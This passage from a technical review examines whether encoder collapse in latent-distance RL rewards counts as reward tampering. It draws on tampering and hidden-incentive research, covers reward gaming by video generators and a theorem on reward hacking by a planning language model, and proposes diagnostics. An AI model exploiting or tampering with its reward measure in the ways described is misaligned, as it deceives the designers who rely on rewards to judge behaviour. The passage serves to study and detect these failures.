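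In a simulated block-pushing task with camera images, Han and colleagues also let the reward and value losses train the encoder, rescaling their gradients at every update to match the size of the prediction gradient. In four of five runs, the demonstration embeddings shrank to nearly a single point for part of training, which never happened in the normal version. During the collapse, the reward could not distinguish demonstrations from the robot's own data. The average number of successes over training fell from 244 to 100, and the three runs that stayed collapsed longest barely succeeded.

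MPAIL2 computes its reward from the embeddings, whereas the Cart Pole agents got theirs from the environment. The experiment still does not test the risk of collapse in BeJEPA, because MPAIL2's reward is a learned score, not a distance, and none of the added gradients came from the actor loss. An RL gradient also does not always cause collapse when the reward is computed from embeddings, since the gradient of BeJEPA's successor loss reaches its encoder and the robot still learned to reach goals.

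### Stopping one predictor's gradient

Yan and colleagues tested two other changes to the gradients. Each stopped one predictor's loss from training the encoder but kept both predictors and the actor loss. They also tried a merged predictor, which estimates the successor feature directly from the state, action and goal. The table gives errors for fixed goals, measured in the simulated room rather than in the embedding space.

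| Version | Closest position (m) | Average position error (m) | Closest heading (°) | Average heading error (°) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full BeJEPA | 0.159 | 0.642 | 2.47 | 24.02 |
| No Successor gradient to the encoder | 0.221 | 0.885 | 3.19 | 25.41 |
| No Dynamic gradient to the encoder | 0.645 | 1.231 | 4.76 | 34.10 |
| Merged predictor | 0.666 | 1.348 | 6.41 | 35.81 |
| BFM-Zero, retrained with position and heading | 0.450 | 0.984 | 8.28 | 46.26 |

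Averages include the time the robot spends travelling, so they are much larger than the closest approach.

Stopping Dynamic's gradient did the most damage. Yan and colleagues attribute the gradient's importance to the noisy long-term targets that an unskilled policy produces. This is plausible because 98% of each target in the successor loss comes from Successor's own lagged prediction and only 2% from an observed embedding. Dynamic's target is always an observed next state, even when the robot falls over.

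Partial merging could also explain the result. All versions quickly learned to track posture, and they differed mainly in how well they controlled position and heading, which the wrist readout does not protect. But Yan and colleagues do not report how similar the embeddings became in each version, so we cannot tell from the errors whether positions merged or learning was slow.

Dynamic's weighted gradient on the encoder also shrank relative to Successor's during training, partly because the schedule reduces Dynamic's weight from 0.1 to 0.001. It was typically 2.6 times as large as Successor's over the first 5 million transitions, 0.2 times as large between 30 and 100 million, and about 0.003 times as large after that. Late in training, Successor, an RL loss, therefore supplied almost all of the prediction gradient to the encoder that defines the reward.

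A linear readout recovered the robot's position and orientation about as well from BeJEPA's final embeddings as from those of the retrained BFM-Zero, so BeJEPA's embeddings had not collapsed completely.

### Tracking and the physical robot

In tracking, the goal changes continually to follow a recorded human motion. Yan and colleagues used 20-second segments from the motion-capture collections AMASS and LAFAN, and measured the average distance between points on the robot's body and their targets in room coordinates. SONIC and Humanoid-GPT are controllers trained to imitate reference motions.

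| Controller | AMASS error (mm) | LAFAN error (mm) |
|---|---|---|
| BeJEPA with online refinement | 219.5 | 543.8 |
| BeJEPA | 278.0 | 584.5 |
| SONIC | 531.5 | 887.5 |
| BFM-Zero, retrained with position and heading | 573.4 | 797.1 |
| Humanoid-GPT | 832.4 | 1,433.1 |

In Yan and colleagues' tests on AMASS, SONIC matched posture relative to the pelvis more closely than BeJEPA did, but it drifted farther from the intended path.

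Online refinement uses Dynamic to predict up to 16 steps ahead and adjusts the actor's actions to follow the reference more closely. It reduced the average delay behind the AMASS motions from 94.8 to 21.2 milliseconds. BeJEPA rewards the robot for being near a goal but does not specify when it should arrive, so some delay is unsurprising even with a sound encoder.

In another simulated test, the robot had to match a posture, a position and a heading at the same time. To succeed, it had to stay within 0.2 metres, 15° of heading and 10° of joint error for half a second. It did so within five seconds in every trial of standing, holding its arms out and squatting slightly. A robot that stayed at its displaced starting point could not have passed, regardless of the reward its encoder assigned.

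On the physical G1, a laser scanner supplied estimates of position and heading. After a kick, the robot returned to its original place in two steps. It also stood up from the ground and, starting from a T-pose, knelt, advanced, turned and returned to the same mark on the floor. Yan and colleagues present these as demonstrations and give no success rates. All network weights were fixed by then, so neither reward drift nor a new collapse could occur on the robot.

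## Whether a collapsed goal distance counts as reward tampering

When the encoder's weights are fixed, BeJEPA's robot can raise its reward only by moving closer to the goal. During training, the reward can also rise because the encoder changes. This resembles reward tampering, in which an agent gains reward by influencing the process that computes it instead of doing the intended task. Whether a collapsed encoder counts as tampering depends on how the agent and that process are defined.

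### Definitions of tampering

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) uses "reward hacking" for any loophole that gives an agent more reward than its designer intended. It distinguishes reward gaming, where the agent exploits a reward function that gives too much reward for undesired behaviour, from reward tampering, where the agent interferes with the computation of the reward. An agent might tamper with the human feedback that trains the reward function, the observations that function takes as input, its code, or the machine register that holds its output. A more accurate reward function can fix gaming, but tampering calls for better protection of the software, hardware and feedback.

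*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) covers only tampering, which it divides into tampering with the reward function and tampering with the function's inputs. A designer expects a reward function to match the intended task under certain conditions, such as the agent leaving the source code and the training feedback alone. An agent tampers with the reward function if its influence makes one of these conditions fail. It tampers with the inputs if it changes how they relate to the relevant facts, beyond the range the designer intended. For example, a self-driving car tampers with its inputs if it exploits a GPS bug to appear to have arrived.

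In one example of function tampering, an agent in a grid world should push diamonds, not rocks, into a goal area. Stepping on certain tiles switches the reward for each rock or diamond between −1 and +1. An agent that maximizes its observed reward sets both rewards to +1 and collects both rocks and diamonds.

A collapsed encoder can fit either description. Collapse changes the reward function itself if that function includes the encoder, but if the function is only the distance formula, collapse changes its inputs, because different places in the world no longer produce different vectors. Everitt and colleagues accept that the classification depends on which part of a system the designer treats as the reward function.

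Everitt and colleagues also discuss rewards computed from an agent's own internal beliefs, which are similar to latent-distance rewards. One predictive model might represent 90% confidence in a fact as (0.9, 0.1), and another as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function that uses these vectors would encourage opposite behaviour under the two models. They note that such a change in representation can come from tampering or simply from further training.

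### Drawing the encoder into the causal diagram

Everitt and colleagues analyse tampering with causal influence diagrams, in which arrows show what affects what. An agent can have an incentive to influence a quantity only if a path of arrows runs from its decision, through that quantity, to its reward. Such a path does not guarantee that the incentive exists.

In the diagram for a latent-distance reward, one chain of arrows runs from the action through the next state and its embedding to the reward. Another runs from the goal observation through the goal embedding to the reward. The encoder's weights have arrows to both embeddings. While the weights are fixed, no arrow leads from the action to them, so the policy can affect the reward only through the state.

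Training adds a longer path from actions to rewards. The states that the policy visits enter the training data, and the data affect the encoder's next weights. Because the encoder defines the reward, an action can change the reward function used to score later behaviour.

A causal influence diagram can also treat the weight update as the decision. The update changes the policy's weights, which affect the reward through actions and states, and the encoder's weights, which affect the reward without going through the state. In *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019) say that different algorithms and training paradigms can lead to different diagrams. A diagram of the policy's decisions and a diagram of the optimizer's can therefore both be correct, but they are useful for different questions.

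### The measure changed, but no action changed it

One argument for calling collapse tampering is that training changes the reward function itself. In the one-dimensional example, the reward rose from −64 to about −0.2 while the agent stood still. Gaming does not describe this well, because the original measure correctly gave the agent's position a low score. Everitt and colleagues' definition of function tampering also requires only influence that breaks one of the designer's conditions, even without a plan or intention. The remedy also supports calling collapse tampering, since a designer would fix the problem by protecting the encoder from the RL loss, and more training images would not help while that loss could still change it.

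The opposing argument is that both papers describe an agent that acts through its policy, and a weight update is not an action. The encoder in the one-dimensional example would have collapsed even if the agent had no control over its position. On this view, the programmer wrote a faulty loss and the optimizer minimized it. The collapse also would not be evidence that the policy had learned to seek control of its reward. Everitt and colleagues point out that an agent has no incentive to tamper with a reward function that already gives every state the maximum reward, as a fully collapsed encoder does.

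The disagreement is mostly about whether to count the training procedure as part of the agent. There is good reason to count it when judging whether a reward curve is trustworthy, because the curve is equally misleading whether the policy or the training procedure reduced the distance. When predicting what the trained policy will do elsewhere, there is good reason to leave the training procedure out. Using one label for all four ways of reducing the distance also obscures the differences between them.

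| Route | What changes the encoder | Does the RL update favour the change because it raises the reward? | Reasonable description |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Attached reward | Gradient of the RL loss through the distance | Yes | Tampering by the training procedure |
| (b) Shared layers | RL loss, with each reward held constant | No | Side effect |
| (c) Constant solution | The encoder's own loss | No | Faulty encoder loss |
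| (d) Policy data | The states that the policy visits | Usually not | Tampering if the policy learns to exploit it |

When the reward is attached, meaning that gradients flow through it into the encoder, training directly selects encoder changes that increase the reward, but the policy need not act to bring them about. When the policy and the reward share layers, a feedback loop may merge the embeddings and raise later rewards, but training does not select any update because of that rise. Counting the shared-layer case as tampering would require a definition that covers side effects, which Everitt and colleagues leave for future work.

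The policy's actions alter the measure only through the data they generate. The expanding ε-sphere is a by-product of faster travel, but a different policy might repeat short trips purely because training on them makes other goals seem closer. That would fit Everitt and colleagues' definition well, since they count influencing the feedback that trains a reward function as function tampering.

Ordinary training gives a policy little reason to learn this. Suppose the short trips lower the reward by 5 points in one episode and raise it by 1 point in each of the next ten. The net gain is 5 points, but if the policy is trained on single-episode returns, only the loss affects whether it learns to make the trips. Discounting has a similar effect within a long episode. With γ = 0.99, a reward 1,000 steps away is weighted by only about 0.00004.

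### Hidden incentives and selection among runs

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies changes in the distribution of a learner's inputs that the learner's own behaviour causes, such as when a news recommender changes its readers' interests. An incentive for such a shift is present if the shift would improve performance. The incentive is hidden if the learner behaves as though it did not exist, and revealed if the learner would pursue it given enough capacity and training. In the short-trips example, the incentive is present, but single-episode training should hide it.

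That protection can fail. In one of Krueger and colleagues' tests, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous action. Defecting always earns half a point more immediately, but cooperating raises the next step's reward by a full point. They set γ to 0, so the agent should maximize only its immediate reward and defect, but in three of five runs Q-learning cooperated about 80 to 90% of the time. Because the agent usually repeated its last action, it mostly saw cooperation follow cooperation, which earned 0, and defection follow defection, which earned −0.5. It therefore credited its current action for a difference that came from its previous one. In principle, Q-learning could make the same mistake with a drifting encoder, crediting an action for high rewards that came from an earlier change in the distances.

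Simple policy-gradient agents passed the test but often failed once population-based training selected among them. This method trains many learners at once, periodically replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best, and varies their settings. It can favour a learner whose earlier behaviour made its present situation easier, even if each learner's loss doesn't account for the future.

The same selection could spread collapsed encoders. If a designer ranks runs by latent-distance reward, a run whose encoder has shrunk every distance ranks near the top, and the next round copies its weights. A stop-gradient would not prevent this, because the selection uses no gradient. The same can happen when a person picks the best of twenty runs from their reward curves. This argument rests on how selection works; Krueger and colleagues did not test latent-distance rewards.

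The proposed remedy, context swapping, moves learners between copies of the environment so that any benefit from one learner's influence on its environment goes to the next learner. It brought undesired behaviour close to baseline levels in simple tests but did not work well in a simulated news recommender. Swapping environments would not help with a goal distance, because each learner would take along the encoder that defines its reward. A designer could instead score each run with another run's encoder, or by its actual success at the goal.

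### Comparing a stop-gradient with current reward function optimization

Everitt and colleagues analyse a defence called current reward function optimization, which they trace to work by Jürgen Schmidhuber in 2007. The agent predicts the states each plan would lead to and scores them all with its current reward function, even if the plan would change that function.

In the one-dimensional example, suppose the agent can either move from 2 to 3 or stay put and halve the encoder's weight w. If it scored each plan with the reward function that would result from it, moving would earn −49 and halving w would earn −16, so it would halve w. If it scored both plans with the current encoder, it would move, because moving would still earn −49, while halving w would leave it 8 units from the goal and earn −64.

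A stop-gradient has a similar effect on learning. It treats the present measure as fixed when computing the gradient of the reward, so the gradient leaves out any reward that would be gained by changing the encoder. But it changes only one derivative in one loss, whereas current reward function optimization determines how the agent chooses among plans.

Everitt and colleagues distinguish two versions of the defence. In the first, the agent expects its later actions to follow whatever reward function exists at that time, so it may try to preserve today's function, even against a correction by its user. In the second, the agent plans as if today's function will govern all its later actions, so it has no reason to preserve or change the function, provided that the function affects the world only through the agent's actions and scores only states. Stop-gradients resemble the second version because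 they leave the encoder open to updates but block any gradient of the RL loss that would change it through the reward.

The analogy fails when other training updates the encoder later. Current reward function optimization removes a reason for the agent to change the measure, but it does not keep the measure correct. Each policy update can use the latest encoder without tampering with it, while a long series of encoder updates merges the states. Everitt and colleagues suggest handling changes in a predictive model by simultaneously updating the reward function that uses it. For a goal distance, this works only if the encoder keeps states apart. Doubling the computed distance restores the reward if training has halved every distance, but no formula applied to the embeddings can distinguish two states that have merged.

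Treutlein and Hudson reach a related conclusion in *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, which concerns systems whose predictions influence the events they predict. They show that training with stop-gradients still leads to fixed points, which are predictions that remain accurate after the system has made them. They warn that such a system may influence outcomes to find a fixed point. A stop-gradient therefore removes one way that training affects an outcome, but the outcome still depends on training.

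### Path-specific objectives and stability

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) treats current reward function optimization as one case of a broader method, the path-specific objective, which rewards an agent only for effects that do not pass through a delicate part of the environment. A part is delicate if designers find it hard to specify a reward for it and deliberately influencing it can easily cause harm.

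In their example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The agent earns 1 for taking the long path and 10 for taking the short one, but a person blocks the short path, and the agent can push them into the river. An ordinary agent pushes the person in. The path-specific objective scores every plan as if the person were still on the path, so pushing gains nothing and the agent takes the long path. But if the agent pushes the person in by accident, it then takes the short path, because it scores its next plans from the new situation.

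If the encoder is the delicate part, the objective scores behaviour as if the encoder's weights will stay as they are, so shrinking distances brings no benefit. But if drift has already shrunk them, the next round of training starts from the smaller distances, much as the agent takes the short path after the accident. Scoring behaviour with the original encoder would avoid this, but would ignore everything the encoder has since learned.

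Farquhar and colleagues therefore add a condition called stability, which requires that side effects on the delicate part be unlikely to do harm. They tested their method on the simulated news recommender, treating users' preferences as delicate. The method reduced the drift in those preferences without much loss of accuracy, but did not eliminate it. Even random recommendations caused some drift, because the simulated users grew more interested in whatever they saw.

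Some encoders may be unstable in the same sense. The dollar-bill failure in FISH may be an example, but ROT learned well in long simulated runs while its encoder kept changing. Designers therefore have to measure stability for each system.

### CoRe and a reward model that stayed put

An agent can also obtain a misleading reward from a measure that hasn't changed. Director's designers, for instance, had to close a loophole near the origin of a sound embedding space. In an Atari example given by Leike and colleagues, researchers froze a learned reward model and trained a new agent on it. The agent's predicted reward rose while its game score fell sharply.

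Video generators turn random noise into a video over many small steps. They work on compressed vectors called latents, which take a lot of computation to decode into pixels. *Video Generation Models Are Good Latent Reward Models* (2025) describes a reward model that scores unfinished latents directly. Gradients pass through this model to the generator, but the update changes only the generator's weights, as in Dreamer. Training alternates these updates with ordinary learning from real videos. On a generator with 14 billion parameters, this method raised the share of test videos with clear motion from 68.06% to 76.39%, so a fixed latent reward can be useful.

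In *CORE*, Su, Han and colleagues (2026) tried a frozen latent reward on a smaller generator (1.3 billion parameters), also with training on real videos. The table gives the reward model's mean scores for 256 generated and 256 real latents, along with two independent measures of video quality.

| Updates | Score of generated latents | Score of real latents | Videos with motion (%) | Imaging quality |
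|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.666 | 0.551 | 68.06 | 67.91 |
| 500 | 0.753 | 0.554 | 54.17 | 67.07 |
| 1,000 | 0.781 | 0.540 | 27.78 | 64.23 |

The scores of real latents barely changed, while those of generated latents rose and the generated videos lost their motion. If the reward model had drifted toward giving everything a high score, the scores of real latents should have risen too. Su and colleagues conclude that the generator had begun producing latents outside the range of the reward model's training examples, and that the reward model still scored them highly. In Leike and colleagues' terms, this is gaming. Without the training on real videos, the failure was much faster. The videos blurred by update 15, the reward reached about 0.95 within 20 updates, and the videos were unusable by update 100.

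In another comparison after 500 updates on a fixed reward, motion hardly changed but imaging quality fell to 60.01. The reward may not have been completely fixed, however. Su and colleagues describe the reward model in these runs as frozen, but they define it as sharing its early layers with the generator, and updates to the generator can change those layers. Scores for real latents stayed steady, which suggests that the reward model's scale changed little, but a change that affected only generated latents would not appear in those scores.

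The proposed remedy, CoRe, trains the last layers of the reward model for about ten steps before each generator update. It trains them on new generated latents and on pairs of real videos in which one is preferred to the other. The pairs are included because a reward model trained only to tell real videos from generated ones could reward realism and ignore quality. The generator gets no extra reward for scoring above a real video for the same prompt, and it also keeps learning from real videos.

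Updating the reward model alone was not enough. In versions with a fixed high target score and none of the other safeguards, the share of videos with motion rose to between 84 and 90%, then fell below 20%. With CoRe, the share reached 86.72% after 600 updates, and the average over six quality measures was 84.05, compared with 81.38 for the original generator. CoRe's imaging quality still fell from 67.91 to 64.40, about as low as the fixed reward's after 1,000 updates. Two similar runs in the appendix had imaging quality near 61.

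One part of CoRe is itself an attached latent-distance reward. With z for the features that the reward model reads, the generator's loss includes

1 − exp(−‖z(generated) − z(real)‖² / 2σ²)

where σ sets how quickly the penalty grows with distance. A stop-gradient holds the real video's features constant, but gradients reach the shared layers through the generated video's features. Training can therefore lower this term by producing a better video or by changing the layers that measure it. Identical features for every video would bring the term to zero. The loss for learning from real videos opposes this, because the same layers must still help turn noise into different videos. Su and colleagues do not report whether features merged, but the gain in average quality came from outside measures that merging could not inflate.

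### A theorem in favour of sharing parameters

CoRe's shared layers let the generator change its own measure. Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans* that sharing layers can instead reduce reward hacking. They train a language model to translate planning problems into a formal language, which a separate program then solves. The solver can show that a translation has a solution, but not that it matches the original problem, so the model may earn a reward for an easier, unfaithful translation.

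One model plays three roles. The Actor writes the translation, the Judge predicts whether the solver will succeed, and the Editor repairs failed attempts. The Actor's reward combines the solver's result with the Judge's score. The roles share about 95% of the parameters.

The hacking gradient is the gradient of the Actor's objective minus a constant times the gradient of true correctness. The theorem is about how much a small step of length 1 in the Actor's weights can gain along this gradient. If the roles are separate models and the Actor has P parameters, the expected largest gain grows as σ√P, where σ is the typical size of the gradient in each direction. If they share layers and the Actor has h private parameters, the expected largest gain grows no faster than σ√h. For example, if P is 7 billion and h is 70 million, sharing layers reduces the bound tenfold.

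Zhang and colleagues assume that the hacking gradient is equally likely to point in any direction. They also assume that the Judge's and Editor's losses respond to every direction in the shared layers, and they count only steps that affect neither role. If neither loss responds to k directions in the shared layers, the bound becomes σ√(h + k).

Counting only such steps leaves out the problem with a shared goal encoder. The encoder serves as the Judge, and collapse raises the reward by changing it. An Actor update cannot change the Judge when the two are separate models, but it can when they share layers, and ordinary gradient descent does not restrict updates to those that leave the Judge unchanged. The assumption of a random direction also fits an attached distance reward poorly, because the reward's gradient consistently points toward smaller distances.

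The theorem's logic applies better when something outside the network keeps the measure accurate. The Judge is trained on the solver's verdicts, and the verdict on a given translation doesn't depend on the model's weights, so a Judge that gave every translation the same score would be wrong about many of them. An encoder trained only to predict its own embeddings has no such outside check.

### Re-scoring behaviour with an earlier encoder

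A simple test can show how much of a rise in reward comes from changes in the encoder. It requires an earlier copy of the encoder, recordings of the agent's behaviour from then and now, and a check on actual success, such as the measured distance from a puck to its target. The old and current encoders each score both sets of recordings, using their own embedding of the goal image.

Suppose the agent in the one-dimensional world used to stop at 2 and now stops at 4, while the encoder's weight has fallen from 1 to 0.25. The goal is still at 10.

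| Behaviour | Earlier encoder | Current encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier, stops at 2 | −64 | −4 |
| Current, stops at 4 | −36 | −2.25 |

The training curve would show a rise from −64 to −2.25. The new behaviour accounts for 28 of those 61.75 points under the earlier encoder, but only 1.75 under the current one. Neither split is the correct one, so reporting all four scores is better. The top row is the clearest sign that the measure changed, because its behaviour is the same in both columns.

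True success then helps to distinguish a changed measure from a fooled one:

| Reward from current encoder | Reward from earlier encoder | True success | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | Flat | Flat | The encoder changed |
| Rises | Rises | Flat | The policy exploits a flaw in the measure |
| Rises | Rises | Rises | Behaviour improved |
| Rises | Flat | Rises | Behaviour improved in a way the earlier encoder cannot detect |

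An earlier encoder may be no better than the current one at measuring distance to the goal, because it may not have been trained on the states that a skilled policy reaches. This is why RIG keeps fine-tuning its encoder. A copy saved before any training would be even worse. The earlier copy should therefore come from a point where its distances agreed with measured ones, and when the two encoders disagree, they should be checked against whether the policy actually reached the goal.

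A designer can find the cause of a change in reward by re-scoring one stored batch of states and goals after each separate update. If the reward rises after the actor's update, the actor loss is changing the encoder. If it changes after the critic's update, the critic loss is changing the encoder, either through the distance itself or through shared layers. The designer can tell which by repeating the update with a stop-gradient on the reward. If the reward changes only after the encoder's own update, the designer can check whether the new policy's data are responsible by retraining a copy of the encoder on data from an earlier policy.

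A step-count distance should fall as the agent gets faster. To tell this from a collapse, the designer can also count the steps the current policy takes between pairs of states and compare those counts with the encoder's predictions. If they agree, the encoder is sound, and any false successes come from the threshold.
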